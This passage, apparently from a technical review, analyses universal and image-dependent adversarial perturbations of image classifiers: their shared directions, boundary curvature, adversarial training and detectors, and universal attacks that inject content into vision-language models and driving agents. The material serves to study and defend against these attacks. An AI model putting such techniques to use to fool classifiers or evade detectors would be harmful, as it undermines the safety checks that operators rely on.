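For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random directions fell slowly. Random directions are a weak baseline, because smoothness alone could produce the difference. A stack of photographs would also have quickly falling singular values, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

In a second, more demanding test, a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors was added to images that had played no part in the decomposition. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole of image space, which has about 150,000 dimensions for ImageNet pictures, fooled it on 10%, and the computed universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. Restricting the random vector to those 100 directions therefore made it nearly four times as effective.

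A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, helps to explain the 38%. The figure of 20,000 for random noise implies that a typical image lies about 50 from its nearest boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a component of around 200 along any given direction in that subspace. If every $r(x)$ lay entirely in the subspace and the boundaries were flat, the vector would carry an image across its nearest boundary whenever its component along $r(x)$ pointed towards the boundary and exceeded 50, which happens about 40% of the time. The same calculation predicts that a random vector from the whole space should fool the network on almost no images, but it fooled the network on 10%. The flat-boundary model is therefore incomplete, and the close match at 38% may be partly luck.

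The columns of $N$ are image-dependent perturbations, and no universal ones were used to build it. The matrix is therefore direct evidence that image-dependent perturbations share directions, which is a specific form of the regularity that Metzen and colleagues claimed a few months later. However, it comes from one network and one attack. It also describes perturbations in isolation, whereas a detector has to find them in a photograph that may itself vary along the same directions.

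Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the perturbation of a single randomly chosen image, computed with DeepFool or the fast method, and scaled it up to a length of 2,000. It fooled CaffeNet far less often than the universal perturbation did, so image-dependent perturbations are better described as sharing a set of directions than as all following one. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, build universal perturbations from image-dependent attacks in general, which suggests that the overlap is not specific to DeepFool.

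### Many universal perturbations for one network

A network has many universal perturbations, and they seem to be distinct solutions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images into different orders. The five had a similar visual texture, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

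This rules out only the simplest version of the shared-directions idea, in which there is a single bad direction. Two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, which is 0.1 for $m = 100$ and 0.06 for $m = 300$. Universal perturbations drawn from a common subspace of a few hundred dimensions would therefore be about as dissimilar as these five.

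An attempt to train away the weakness to universal perturbations supports the same conclusion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, with a 50% chance of adding one of the ten to each image. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds didn't help.

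Zhang and colleagues find the poor result of the original fine-tuning unsurprising, because the network learns to withstand ten fixed patterns. Ordinary adversarial training instead computes new perturbations as the network changes. Later defences apply this to universal perturbations by updating the perturbation and the network together. Zhang and colleagues report that a version with a separate perturbation for each class was much more robust. The original result therefore shows that ten examples did not cover the directions, but it is little evidence of how many there are.

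### A network without the shared subspace

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the singular-value analysis on handwritten digits, using the fast method instead of DeepFool. For an ordinary network, the singular values again fell quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on an average of 36% of images. For an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and random vectors chosen the same way fooled it on an average of 1.7% of images.

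They conclude that the adversarially trained network's perturbations do not share directions. The drop from 36% to 1.7% is not enough to establish this. An adversarially trained network withstands larger perturbations in every direction, so a vector within the same size limit would fool it less often even if its perturbations shared directions as much as before. The singular values are better evidence, because scaling the perturbations does not change how quickly these values fall. This evidence suggests that shared directions depend on how the classifier was trained and are not a general property of adversarial perturbations. Metzen and colleagues trained their classifiers in the usual way, which favours shared directions.

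Gupta and colleagues also traced some of the shared structure to the network's weights. They took a trained network, removed its activation functions and replaced one kind of pooling with another, which left a purely linear network with a matrix $U$ of weights, one row $u_i$ for each of $K$ classes. Their perturbation for class $j$ is

$$\Delta x_j = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i - u_j\right)$$

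This perturbation lowers the score of class $j$ and raises the average score of the others. An attacker can compute it without any images but has to know the class of each image being attacked. It fooled the original networks on 87% of handwritten digits, 52% of CIFAR-10 images and 34 to 51% of ImageNet images, depending on the network. On VGG-16, the average fooling rate was 46%, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. For the ordinary digit network, this perturbation also lay close to the first few singular vectors of the image-dependent ones. So some of what the image-dependent perturbations share comes from the part of the network that acts the same way on every image.

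### Shared directions do not guarantee a universal perturbation

The minimal perturbations of a linear classifier with two classes all lie on one line, so their directions are as regular as possible. Yet if the classes are the same size, no single vector can fool the classifier on more than half the images, because a vector that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other further from it. For the same reason, Goodfellow and colleagues had to reverse the sign of their speckled pattern for one of the two digits.

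The limit is higher with more classes. If a vector raises one class's score in a linear classifier more than it raises any other class's score, a long enough version of that vector will move every image into that class. It could fool the classifier on 90% of images with ten classes of equal size, and on 99.9% with a thousand. The dominant labels suggest that universal perturbations for deep networks work in a similar way.

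Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove what quickly falling singular values do guarantee. They consider two classes and use the direction of the classifier's gradient at each image, which close to a smooth boundary is nearly the direction of $r(x)$. Let $s_k$ be the share of the total squared length of these directions that falls within the $k$ leading ones. Then for any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s_k}$, at least a share

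$$\frac{s_k - \alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

of the images have a gradient direction with a component of length $\alpha$ or more in those $k$ directions. If the leading directions contain half the total, for example, at least a third of the images have a component of 0.5 or more. An attack confined to the $k$ directions can then reach the boundary for these images, with perturbations about twice as long as the shortest ones if the boundary is nearly flat.

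The guarantee allows the attack to use a different vector in the subspace for each image, so it doesn't imply that one vector will work for most images. It explains why attacks that search only a few directions succeed, and it would give a detector a small set of directions to learn.

### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tried to close this gap with two theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). For simplicity, both theorems assume every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary.

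The first theorem assumes a boundary that is flat near each image. If all the minimal perturbations lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, there is a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \leq \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that either adding or subtracting $v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images. The choice between adding and subtracting gets around the problem of two classes, but a real universal perturbation doesn't have that choice. For a linear classifier, $m$ is one less than the number of classes. With $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is about 25 for ten classes and 260 for a thousand. Random noise needs a length of around $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, or about 390 for ImageNet. In deep networks $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model can't fully explain why universal perturbations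 are so small.

The second theorem lets the boundary curve around the image. Suppose that an image's class occupies, in some plane through the image, a disc with a radius of 50, and that the image is at distance 1 from the edge. A step at right angles to the shortest exit reaches the edge after $\sqrt{2 \cdot 50 - 1}$, or about 10. Along a flat boundary the same step would never arrive. The disc also curves towards the image on both sides, so $v$ and $-v$ work equally well, and the problem of the sign disappears. If the boundary curves this way near most images, along most directions of one $m$-dimensional subspace, then there is a single vector with

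$$\|v\|_2 \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\kappa^{-1} + \kappa^{-1/2}$$

that changes the label of nearly all of them. Here $\kappa$ measures the strength of the curvature, and the stronger it is, the smaller the perturbation can be.

The theorem also implies that random vectors from the curved subspace should be universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 images. They used DeepFool-like minimal perturbations to find the boundary near 100 training images, averaged the second derivatives there, and kept the directions of strongest positive curvature. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors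 from the subspace of minimal perturbations, which the singular-value analysis finds, did markedly worse.

This explains several earlier findings. The curved subspace has many directions, so universal perturbations can differ from each other, and a network retrained on a few of them can still be fooled by others. LeNet and a second CIFAR-10 network had strongly overlapping curved subspaces, which helps explain why universal perturbations transfer.

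The second theorem makes no assumption about the direction of $r(x)$, which matters for detection. The shortest path to the boundary could point in a different direction for every image, even if the boundary curved along the same directions near all of them. Universal perturbations would then reveal directions of curvature that images share, but not necessarily directions that image-dependent perturbations share. In practice, the two sets of directions overlap. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) cites earlier measurements in which DeepFool perturbations had relatively large components along the high-curvature directions.

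Jetley and colleagues extended the analysis by finding curved directions for each class separately. Moving an image either way along a positively curved direction raised that class's score until the network chose it. Moving the image along a negatively curved direction lowered the score, and flat directions made little difference. In one example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes made the network classify a deer as a frog, and the same pattern had much the same effect on other images. The network also relies on these directions to classify clean images, so suppressing them to block attacks reduces accuracy. This supports the idea of shared directions but complicates the geometric argument of boundary tilting, in which the dangerous directions are the useless, thin ones.

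Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature theory's conditions refer to the closest boundary point of every image, which makes them hard to check, and that the subspace has to align with the gradients across the whole dataset. The digit experiments also don't fit the theory well. Gupta and colleagues fitted a plane to each of 81 boundaries between pairs of classes. For the ordinary network, 38 planes fitted very well ($R^2$ of at least 0.9), and for the adversarially trained one none did. So the network with the flatter boundaries was the one with shared directions. This suggests that flat boundaries with similar orientations can be enough to produce shared directions, at least on an easy task with ten classes. It does not refute the theory, because a plane fitted to a whole boundary may miss curvature close to the images, and because curvature only helps the attacker if it has the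 right sign and recurs along the same directions.

### Universal perturbations without shared directions

The reverse implication fails too, and Dohmatob and colleagues supply a clean example. Let one class fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, with its images spread evenly inside, and let everything outside belong to the other class. Choose any direction and move every image a distance $\varepsilon$ along it. The share that leaves the ball is at least

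$$1 - e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}$$

With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 98%, so every direction is universal. But the shortest way out of the ball is straight outwards from the centre, which is a different direction for every image. If the minimal perturbations were stacked in a matrix, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did, its singular values would fall as slowly as those of random directions.

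The ball is a poor model of an image classifier. Random noise works as well on the ball as any computed perturbation, whereas random noise fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images and the universal perturbation of the same size fooled it on 85%. The example is still useful because it separates two properties that usually occur together in deep networks.

Even with a fixed classifier, how regular the perturbations are depends on how the attack chooses them. An attacker could keep a large collection of universal perturbations and pick one at random for each image. Two images would then rarely get similar perturbations, even though each perturbation is universal. If the collection came from a 100-dimensional subspace, a detector might still learn the subspace. A more varied collection would leave the detector less regularity to learn.

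Zhang and colleagues describe how Dai and Shu modified the original algorithm. Dai and Shu noticed that the smallest perturbation DeepFool finds at each step is not the most useful one for building a universal perturbation. They instead chose the perturbation whose orientation was most like the previous one, and raised the fooling rate by 9%. So a single image often has several perturbations that work, in different directions, and an attack can make its choices more or less alike without giving up much. DeepFool always takes the nearest boundary, so the concentration seen in the singular-value analysis depends on both that rule and the network.

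### Edges and waves

Some universal perturbations can be found without any reference to class boundaries. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the vector that most disturbs the output of one hidden layer, summed over a batch of images. For a small perturbation, the change in the layer's output is approximately $J_i(x)\varepsilon$, where $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives at image $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation. They solved

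$$\max_{\varepsilon}\; \sum_{x_j \in X_b} \|J_i(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\varepsilon\|_\infty = 10$$

where $X_b$ is the batch and $q$ sets how the change is measured (they mostly used 10). The method needs no labels and never checks whether an image has crossed a boundary.

With 64 images, perturbations from the best layer of each network had fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. Layers near the input tended to work better than those near the output, and the perturbations looked like fields of edges. The perturbation from an early layer of VGG-19 was also the most effective on other networks, and sometimes fooled them more often than their own perturbations did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that noise resembling edges disrupts all such networks because they all learn to detect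 edges.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku, 2019) used an even simpler pattern, a single wave from the Fourier decomposition of images. One such wave changed the predictions for around 40% of inputs across various architectures at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 10 out of 255, and for around 70% at 20 out of 255.

These results weaken the claim that universal perturbations reveal the geometry of class boundaries specifically. If early layers respond strongly to certain edges and waves in every image, input gradients will contain those patterns whatever the classes are, and so will perturbations computed from those gradients. This may partly explain why the singular values fall quickly. A detector could learn these patterns just as well, but its success would then be evidence more about the network's filters than about its class boundaries.

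### Current vision-language models

Recent work has applied universal perturbations to vision-language models, which process both images and text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that learns one image perturbation and one word substitution on a model the attacker controls, then applies both to other models whose training data and tasks the attacker doesn't know. *LAMP* (2026) applies a universal perturbation to models that answer questions about several images at once. The perturbation still succeeded 70% of the time against a model protected by one of the defences tested.

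For models that produce text, the fooling rate alone no longer fully measures an attack's success. *VisInject* (2026) distinguishes disruption, where the answer changes, from injection, where the model gives the content the attacker wanted. Its dataset contains 21 universal images, 147 photographs altered with them and 6,615 pairs of responses. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), nobody had previously evaluated universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models.

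These studies show that fixed patterns still work on much larger models than CaffeNet. As the ball example shows, that alone does not establish that image-dependent perturbations of these models share directions. Showing that they do requires stacking the image-dependent perturbations and decomposing them, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) applies a singular value decomposition to each adversarial perturbation separately, treating it as a grid of pixels. For 1,000 images, the changes were concentrated in a few singular values per image, so each perturbation has a simple structure, with rows and columns that largely repeat one another. Two such perturbations can still point in unrelated directions. A detector might be able to use this simple structure, but that would be a different kind of regularity from a shared direction.

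*CIVA* (2026) comes closer to the 2016 analysis. It attacks agents that act on camera images using a learned model of their surroundings. The attack first computes a separate perturbation for every frame of an undisturbed run, using many gradient steps. It stacks these perturbations, each with 12,288 values, extracts the leading singular vectors, and from then on uses only perturbations in their span. The perturbations for individual frames are independent of each other and change abruptly between frames, so it isn't obvious that they would share a subspace. But the frames of one run resemble each other much more than ImageNet images do, so any overlap among their perturbations is weaker evidence of regularity than the overlap in ImageNet.

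## How universal and image-dependent perturbations differ

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every image can do at least as much damage as one who must use a single vector of the same size, since the first attacker is free to use that vector every time. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, write this as an ordering of the classifier's average loss $L$, a number that grows as its answers get worse:

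$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big] \;\leq\; \sup_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\xi,y)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\xi(x)} L(x+\xi(x),y)\Big]$$

The left term is the loss on clean images $x$ with labels $y$. The middle term is the loss when the attacker adds the most damaging single perturbation $\xi$ to all the images, and the right term is the loss when the attacker chooses the most damaging perturbation for each image. A universal attacker must choose the perturbation before seeing the images it will be added to, which weakens the attack and also changes what the perturbation contains.

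### Recognisable shapes

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared universal and image-dependent perturbations computed with the same many-step gradient attack and the same size limits. They used ResNet-18 networks and ten broad ImageNet classes, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck". All the perturbations were targeted, meaning that each was meant to make the network predict a class chosen in advance.

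When magnified, the image-dependent perturbations looked like static, while the universal ones contained bird heads, outlines of cars and mushrooms. To find out whether the network responds to these shapes, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares out of a perturbation and tested each one separately. For the $\ell_2$ perturbations, they first scaled the squares to the same $\ell_2$ norm, because some were stronger than others. The squares that most often produced the target class were also the ones in which it was easiest to recognise by eye.

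They also shifted each perturbation horizontally or vertically before adding it. Image-dependent perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels produced the target class 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes, while universal perturbations kept part of their effect. Park and colleagues point out that this is roughly to be expected, because a universal perturbation works on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. If the network classifies a picture the same way after it is shifted, moving the picture under the perturbation has the same effect as moving the perturbation over the picture.

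Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the small inner products between universal perturbations for one network as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt this, because their own universal perturbations for a given class looked alike whatever the starting point, and a penalty meant to make them differ mostly rearranged the same motifs. Shifting a motif, such as a bird's head, twenty pixels to the left can reduce its inner product with the original to almost zero. A detector built from convolutions could still recognise the motif, because convolutions apply the same filters across the whole image. Perturbations can therefore be regular without sharing directions in image space.

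### Training a network on perturbations alone

Park and colleagues tested whether perturbations that look like birds contain more information about birds. They used universal and image-dependent perturbations separately to repeat the mislabelled-image experiments that Kumano and colleagues set out to explain. In these experiments, a network learns only from perturbed images labelled with the class the attack targeted. Park and colleagues chose that class at random for each image, so the original photographs contained no information about the labels. They then tested the trained networks on clean photographs.

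| Images and type of size limit | Accuracy after training on image-dependent perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten broad classes, $\ell_2$ | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet, ten broad classes, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. Universal perturbations fail on some images, so Park and colleagues kept only the images on which the perturbations worked and reduced the other training set to the same size. They also used the same universal perturbation for a whole batch of images, but using a larger number of distinct perturbations raised the accuracy only marginally.

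With scores this low, the network might have learned only from faint traces of ordinary, visible features. To test this, Park and colleagues chose each image's target class based on its true class (labelling all trucks as the next class in the list, for example), so that visible features would lead to the wrong answer. Accuracy still reached 19.1% for the $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Universal perturbations therefore contain some of the subtle class information found in image-dependent ones, but much less.

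Accuracy falls as soon as a perturbation has to work for more than one image. It was 57.1% for perturbations computed for pairs of images, 34.3% for groups of sixteen, and 21.8% for groups of thirty-two. Having to divide the size limit between images does not explain the drop, because accuracy was still 76.6% when Park and colleagues halved the limit for single images. Computing the universal perturbations from images of a single class did not help much either.

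The 74.5% matters more for detectability than the 23.2%, because it shows that separately computed perturbations towards the same class share content a network can learn on ImageNet photographs, as earlier experiments had found on CIFAR-10. The low score for universal perturbations doesn't make them harder to detect, because a detector only has to memorise a fixed pattern, which a network can do perfectly without learning anything about real birds.

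Universal perturbations also transferred less well to a second ResNet-18 and to VGG16, even when Park and colleagues counted only images on which the perturbation had worked against the original network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported high transfer rates, but they counted any change of label, whereas Park and colleagues required the second network to choose the target class.

### Adding features and hiding them

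The survey by Zhang and colleagues summarises an analysis of whether the image or the perturbation has more influence on the network's output. The analysis used the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Universal perturbations influenced the output more than the images did, so they act as features in their own right, and the images behave like noise added to them. Image-dependent perturbations did not dominate in this way, so they work only in combination with their images.

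Mummadi and colleagues suggest a reason. In a street scene, they found that an image-dependent perturbation added structure from the scene the attacker wanted the network to see, such as vegetation, and weakened existing structure, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't weaken windowsills because the attacker doesn't know where they will be, so it compensates by adding stronger patterns. Their evidence is a single scene, but a later study of many images found the same kind of weakening.

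Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that image-dependent perturbations contain recognisable shapes too, hidden by noise that differs from network to network. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. When the attack had no target class, the average resembled the photograph's subject with its brightness inverted, so adding it lowered the subject's contrast. They call this the masking effect. Targeted attacks more often had a generation effect, in which features of another class appeared.

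Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation from the iterative method picked the photograph's class from the list of 20 with 80.7% average accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, scored 56% on the same perturbations. It scored 5.5% on perturbations computed from one network, which is no better than chance. Averaging also strengthened the attack. When all perturbations were scaled to the same size, those from a single network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%.

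Most of the drop in accuracy came from the part of the perturbation over the object. When Menn and colleagues kept only that part, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, compared with 61% to 69% when they kept only the part over the background. They also report that perturbations from different attacks became more alike when summed over many networks, which is relevant to whether attacks produce consistent perturbations.

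In the masking effect, a common rule relates each perturbation to its image, but the perturbations share no common vector, since the negative of a shark and the negative of a teapot are different pictures. It is uncertain whether a detector could use this rule, because it sees the perturbation of only one network, in which VGG-16 recognised nothing, and that perturbation is already mixed with the photograph.

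### Shared and singular perturbations

*Universality, Robustness, and Detectability of Adversarial Perturbations under Adversarial Training* (Metzen, 2018) classifies perturbations by their effect instead of by how the attacker computes them. Shared perturbations fool a classifier on many inputs, and singular ones fool it on few. Universal perturbations are the extreme case of shared ones, but a perturbation computed for one image can also be shared. Metzen concludes that adversarial training removes shared perturbations far better than singular ones, and that a detector can still find the singular ones easily.

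"Singular" here means particular to a few inputs. It has nothing to do with singular values or singular vectors, and mixing the two up gets the meaning backwards: the perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets built from singular vectors are universal, and so belong to the shared kind. (A large singular value doesn't guarantee a high fooling rate either, as they found when they compared layers.)

If Metzen is right, a perturbation can be detectable without fooling the classifier on most images. That would be important support for the 2017 claim, but the abstract of the 2018 paper states the result without an experimental design or figures. The result would also leave open what the detector had recognised. Image-dependent perturbations can share directions, because a perturbation just long enough to push one image over a decision boundary will fail on images further from the boundary, even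 if it points in exactly the direction that would fool them. They can also carry marks of the attack algorithm.

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet. It misclassified 46.2% of clean images, and universal perturbations raised the error rate only to 48.7% on average. The training made the network almost immune to these perturbations, but it also nearly doubled the error rate on clean images, which is 23.9% for an ordinary ResNet50. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to withstand $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 6. Image-dependent attacks of that size still lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 59.8%, whereas they used a size of 30 to obtain a universal perturbation for the same network.

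Mummadi and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training against universal perturbations. Computing a new universal perturbation at every training step would take far too long, so their method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch of training images into small groups and computes one perturbation per group. With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training. As the groups get larger, the perturbations become closer to universal ones, while the amount of computation stays about the same. The researchers also capped the loss the attack could gain from any single image, because it would otherwise raise the loss only by making the model's predictions extremely wrong on a few images.

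One measure of robustness is the smallest $\ell_\infty$ size at which a universal perturbation makes a network misclassify 75% of images. A search found this size to be 14.9 out of 255 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Shared adversarial training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 without reducing accuracy on clean images, and to 44.1 when accuracy was allowed to fall from 93% to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 of these values. On 200 ImageNet classes, the size rose from 8.4 to 25.6 while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

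Only the street-scene experiment compares universal and image-dependent perturbations on the same networks. The task was to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, and the attack had to make the labels of 95% of the pixels match those of a different scene. The two trained networks did about equally well on clean images.

| Training of the network | Smallest successful image-dependent perturbation | Smallest successful universal perturbation |
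|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 |

All sizes are $\ell_\infty$ on the scale of 0 to 255, and each is the smallest that the search found, so smaller ones may exist. Adversarial training multiplied the size needed for an image-dependent attack by four and the size needed for a universal attack by about three, so in proportion it did no better against universal perturbations. But after training, the image-dependent perturbation has a size of 11, which is still faint, while the universal one has a size of 62.5, which is plain to see. Only the image-dependent perturbations therefore remain a hidden threat. This supports Metzen's distinction, but part of the explanation is that universal perturbations already had to be larger before adversarial training.

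Shared adversarial training gave the best protection against universal perturbations, but only about half as much protection against image-dependent ones as ordinary adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that a perturbation computed for a whole group of images can do little except add structure, so the network learns to ignore added structure but not to cope when the evidence it relies on is weakened.

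### Two detection problems

A simplified calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much harder detection becomes when the perturbation varies. Suppose that clean inputs are white noise, meaning that every pixel value varies independently around zero with standard deviation $s$, and that the attacker always adds the same vector $v$, which the detector knows. The detector projects the input on $v$:

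$$T(x) = \frac{v^\top x}{\|v\|_2}$$

$T$ has mean zero on clean inputs and mean $\|v\|_2$ on attacked ones, with standard deviation $s$ in both cases, so the two means are $\|v\|_2/s$ standard deviations apart. When they are 4 standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them classifies 98% of inputs correctly.

If the attacker instead chooses a random direction for each input, the detector has no known direction to project on and can only check whether the input is longer than usual. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the squared length of a clean input has a standard deviation of about $78s^2$, and a perturbation of length $4s$ adds only $16s^2$ on average. The detector's accuracy therefore drops to 54%, barely better than guessing.

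Much of this gap closes when the perturbations share directions. If they all lie in a 100-dimensional subspace that the detector knows, the detector can ignore everything outside it, and accuracy rises to about 70%. With ten dimensions, accuracy is about 88%. A detector can therefore use the quickly falling singular values that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, even when no single vector fools most images.

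Unlike white noise, photographs vary a lot along smooth patterns and little along fine-grained ones, so a perturbation's texture can make it easier or harder to detect. A detector can also use a photograph to work out which way an attack would push it, which is impossible with white noise. Metzen and colleagues suggested that their detector may do this by implicitly learning the directions to nearby boundaries. Detecting an image-dependent perturbation would then be close to the easier problem of detecting a universal one.

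A defender can also exploit a fixed vector in other ways. Averaging a thousand attacked inputs shrinks the noise in each pixel value by a factor of about 32 and leaves $v$ intact, whereas perturbations in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary universal attack easily attracts attention because images of every class are suddenly misclassified. Some newer attacks therefore leave most classes unaffected.

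### Detectors for universal perturbations

The projection has a direct descendant for photographs. Goel and Moulin (2020), in *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is if it has been attacked with how probable it is if it is clean. For weak perturbations, the best test reduces to

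$$T(x) = \max_{t}\;\big(-\bar{h}_t^\top\,\nabla_x \ln p_0(x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability density of clean images, and $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the universal perturbations aimed at class $t$. The gradient points towards more typical images. If an input has moved away from typical images in the direction of one of these averages, $T$ is large and the detector flags it.

Nobody knows $p_0$ for photographs, so Goel and Moulin convert each picture to grey, cut it into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and treat the tiles as independent draws from one normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Tile $x_i$ then contributes $(\bar{h}_t)_i^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_i - \mu)$. This is the same projection as before, except that $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to patterns common in photographs. Goel and Moulin estimate the parameters from clean images and known perturbations, then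 fine-tune them on clean and perturbed examples.

When half the images were clean and half were perturbed, the detector was right 94.7 to 98.6% of the time for nine classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. An older, more complicated detector, which first trains a network to remove the perturbation, scored 94.0 to 97.9%. The newer detector does as well with a simple formula, which suggests that the task needs little more than matching against templates.

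A third detector, which feeds an image's principal components to a linear classifier, did much worse, scoring 58 to 68% on the two smaller collections and 50% on ImageNet. It had earlier had low error rates on untargeted universal perturbations of face photographs. Goel and Moulin had warned that such results might not generalise, because untargeted perturbations push images into only a few labels. Their own test used between 500 and 2,000 different perturbations per classifier, spread over all the classes. Success against a few fixed patterns is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work against many. Their own detector's results also call for caution, because they held back images for the test but describe no held-back perturbations, so it may have been tested on patterns whose averages it already had.

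HyperNeuron, the detector by Co and colleagues, doesn't need templates. It is based on the idea that a perturbation must cause unusually strong activity inside the network to override many different images. The detector averages each feature map in one layer over the image and calculates how many standard deviations each average lies above its usual value for clean images. It raises an alarm if the mean of the highest scores exceeds a threshold. Co and colleagues used universal attacks to choose the layer, but the baseline comes from clean images alone.

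The detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen perturbed image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.95 for a universal perturbation that fooled ResNet50 on 83.5% of ImageNet images. A combined version that also detects adversarial patches (conspicuous stickers that cover part of a picture) reduced the share of universally perturbed images that were misclassified and went undetected from 80.3% to 13.5%. It also reduced the share of clean images that the system accepted and classified correctly from 76.1% to 72.9%. The check added 0.86 milliseconds per image.

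Across attacks and sizes, perturbations that fooled more images were generally easier to detect. Co and colleagues call this a trade-off between detectability and universality, and they find that it is weaker but still present when the attacker designs the perturbation to evade the detector. The trade-off matters in practice because some attackers must use universal perturbations. For example, a website owner who wants to hide advertisements from an ad blocker that examines the rendered page can't know what the rest of the page will look like. For such attacks, the detector's AUC was above 0.99.

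HyperNeuron's idea is consistent with the finding that universal perturbations dominate the images they are added to. That finding gives no reason to expect an image-dependent perturbation to dominate its image, since it has to move only that image across one boundary. Strong activity may still be a sign of an image-dependent perturbation, because Gorton and Lewis found that a many-step attack nearly tripled the number of active features at a late stage of ResNet18.

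### Universal perturbations as probes

A defender can also use a universal perturbation to detect attacks that are specific to one input. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* for BERT, a language model they had trained to classify texts. They wanted to detect attacks that replace words in a particular text until the classifier's output changes.

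BERT represents a text as lists of numbers, and Gao and colleagues computed a universal vector $\delta$ in that space. They did not need the classifier's training data. They took sentences from an unrelated collection, adjusted their representations until the classifier was more than 85% confident about them, and then searched for one vector of fixed length that overturned most of its answers. To check a new text $x$, the method runs the classifier twice and raises an alarm if

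$$f(x) \neq f(x + w\,\delta)$$

with the strength $w$ set to 0.5 throughout. The attacks keep a text as close as possible to the original, which leaves it near the class boundary, where a push that a normal text withstands can change the answer.

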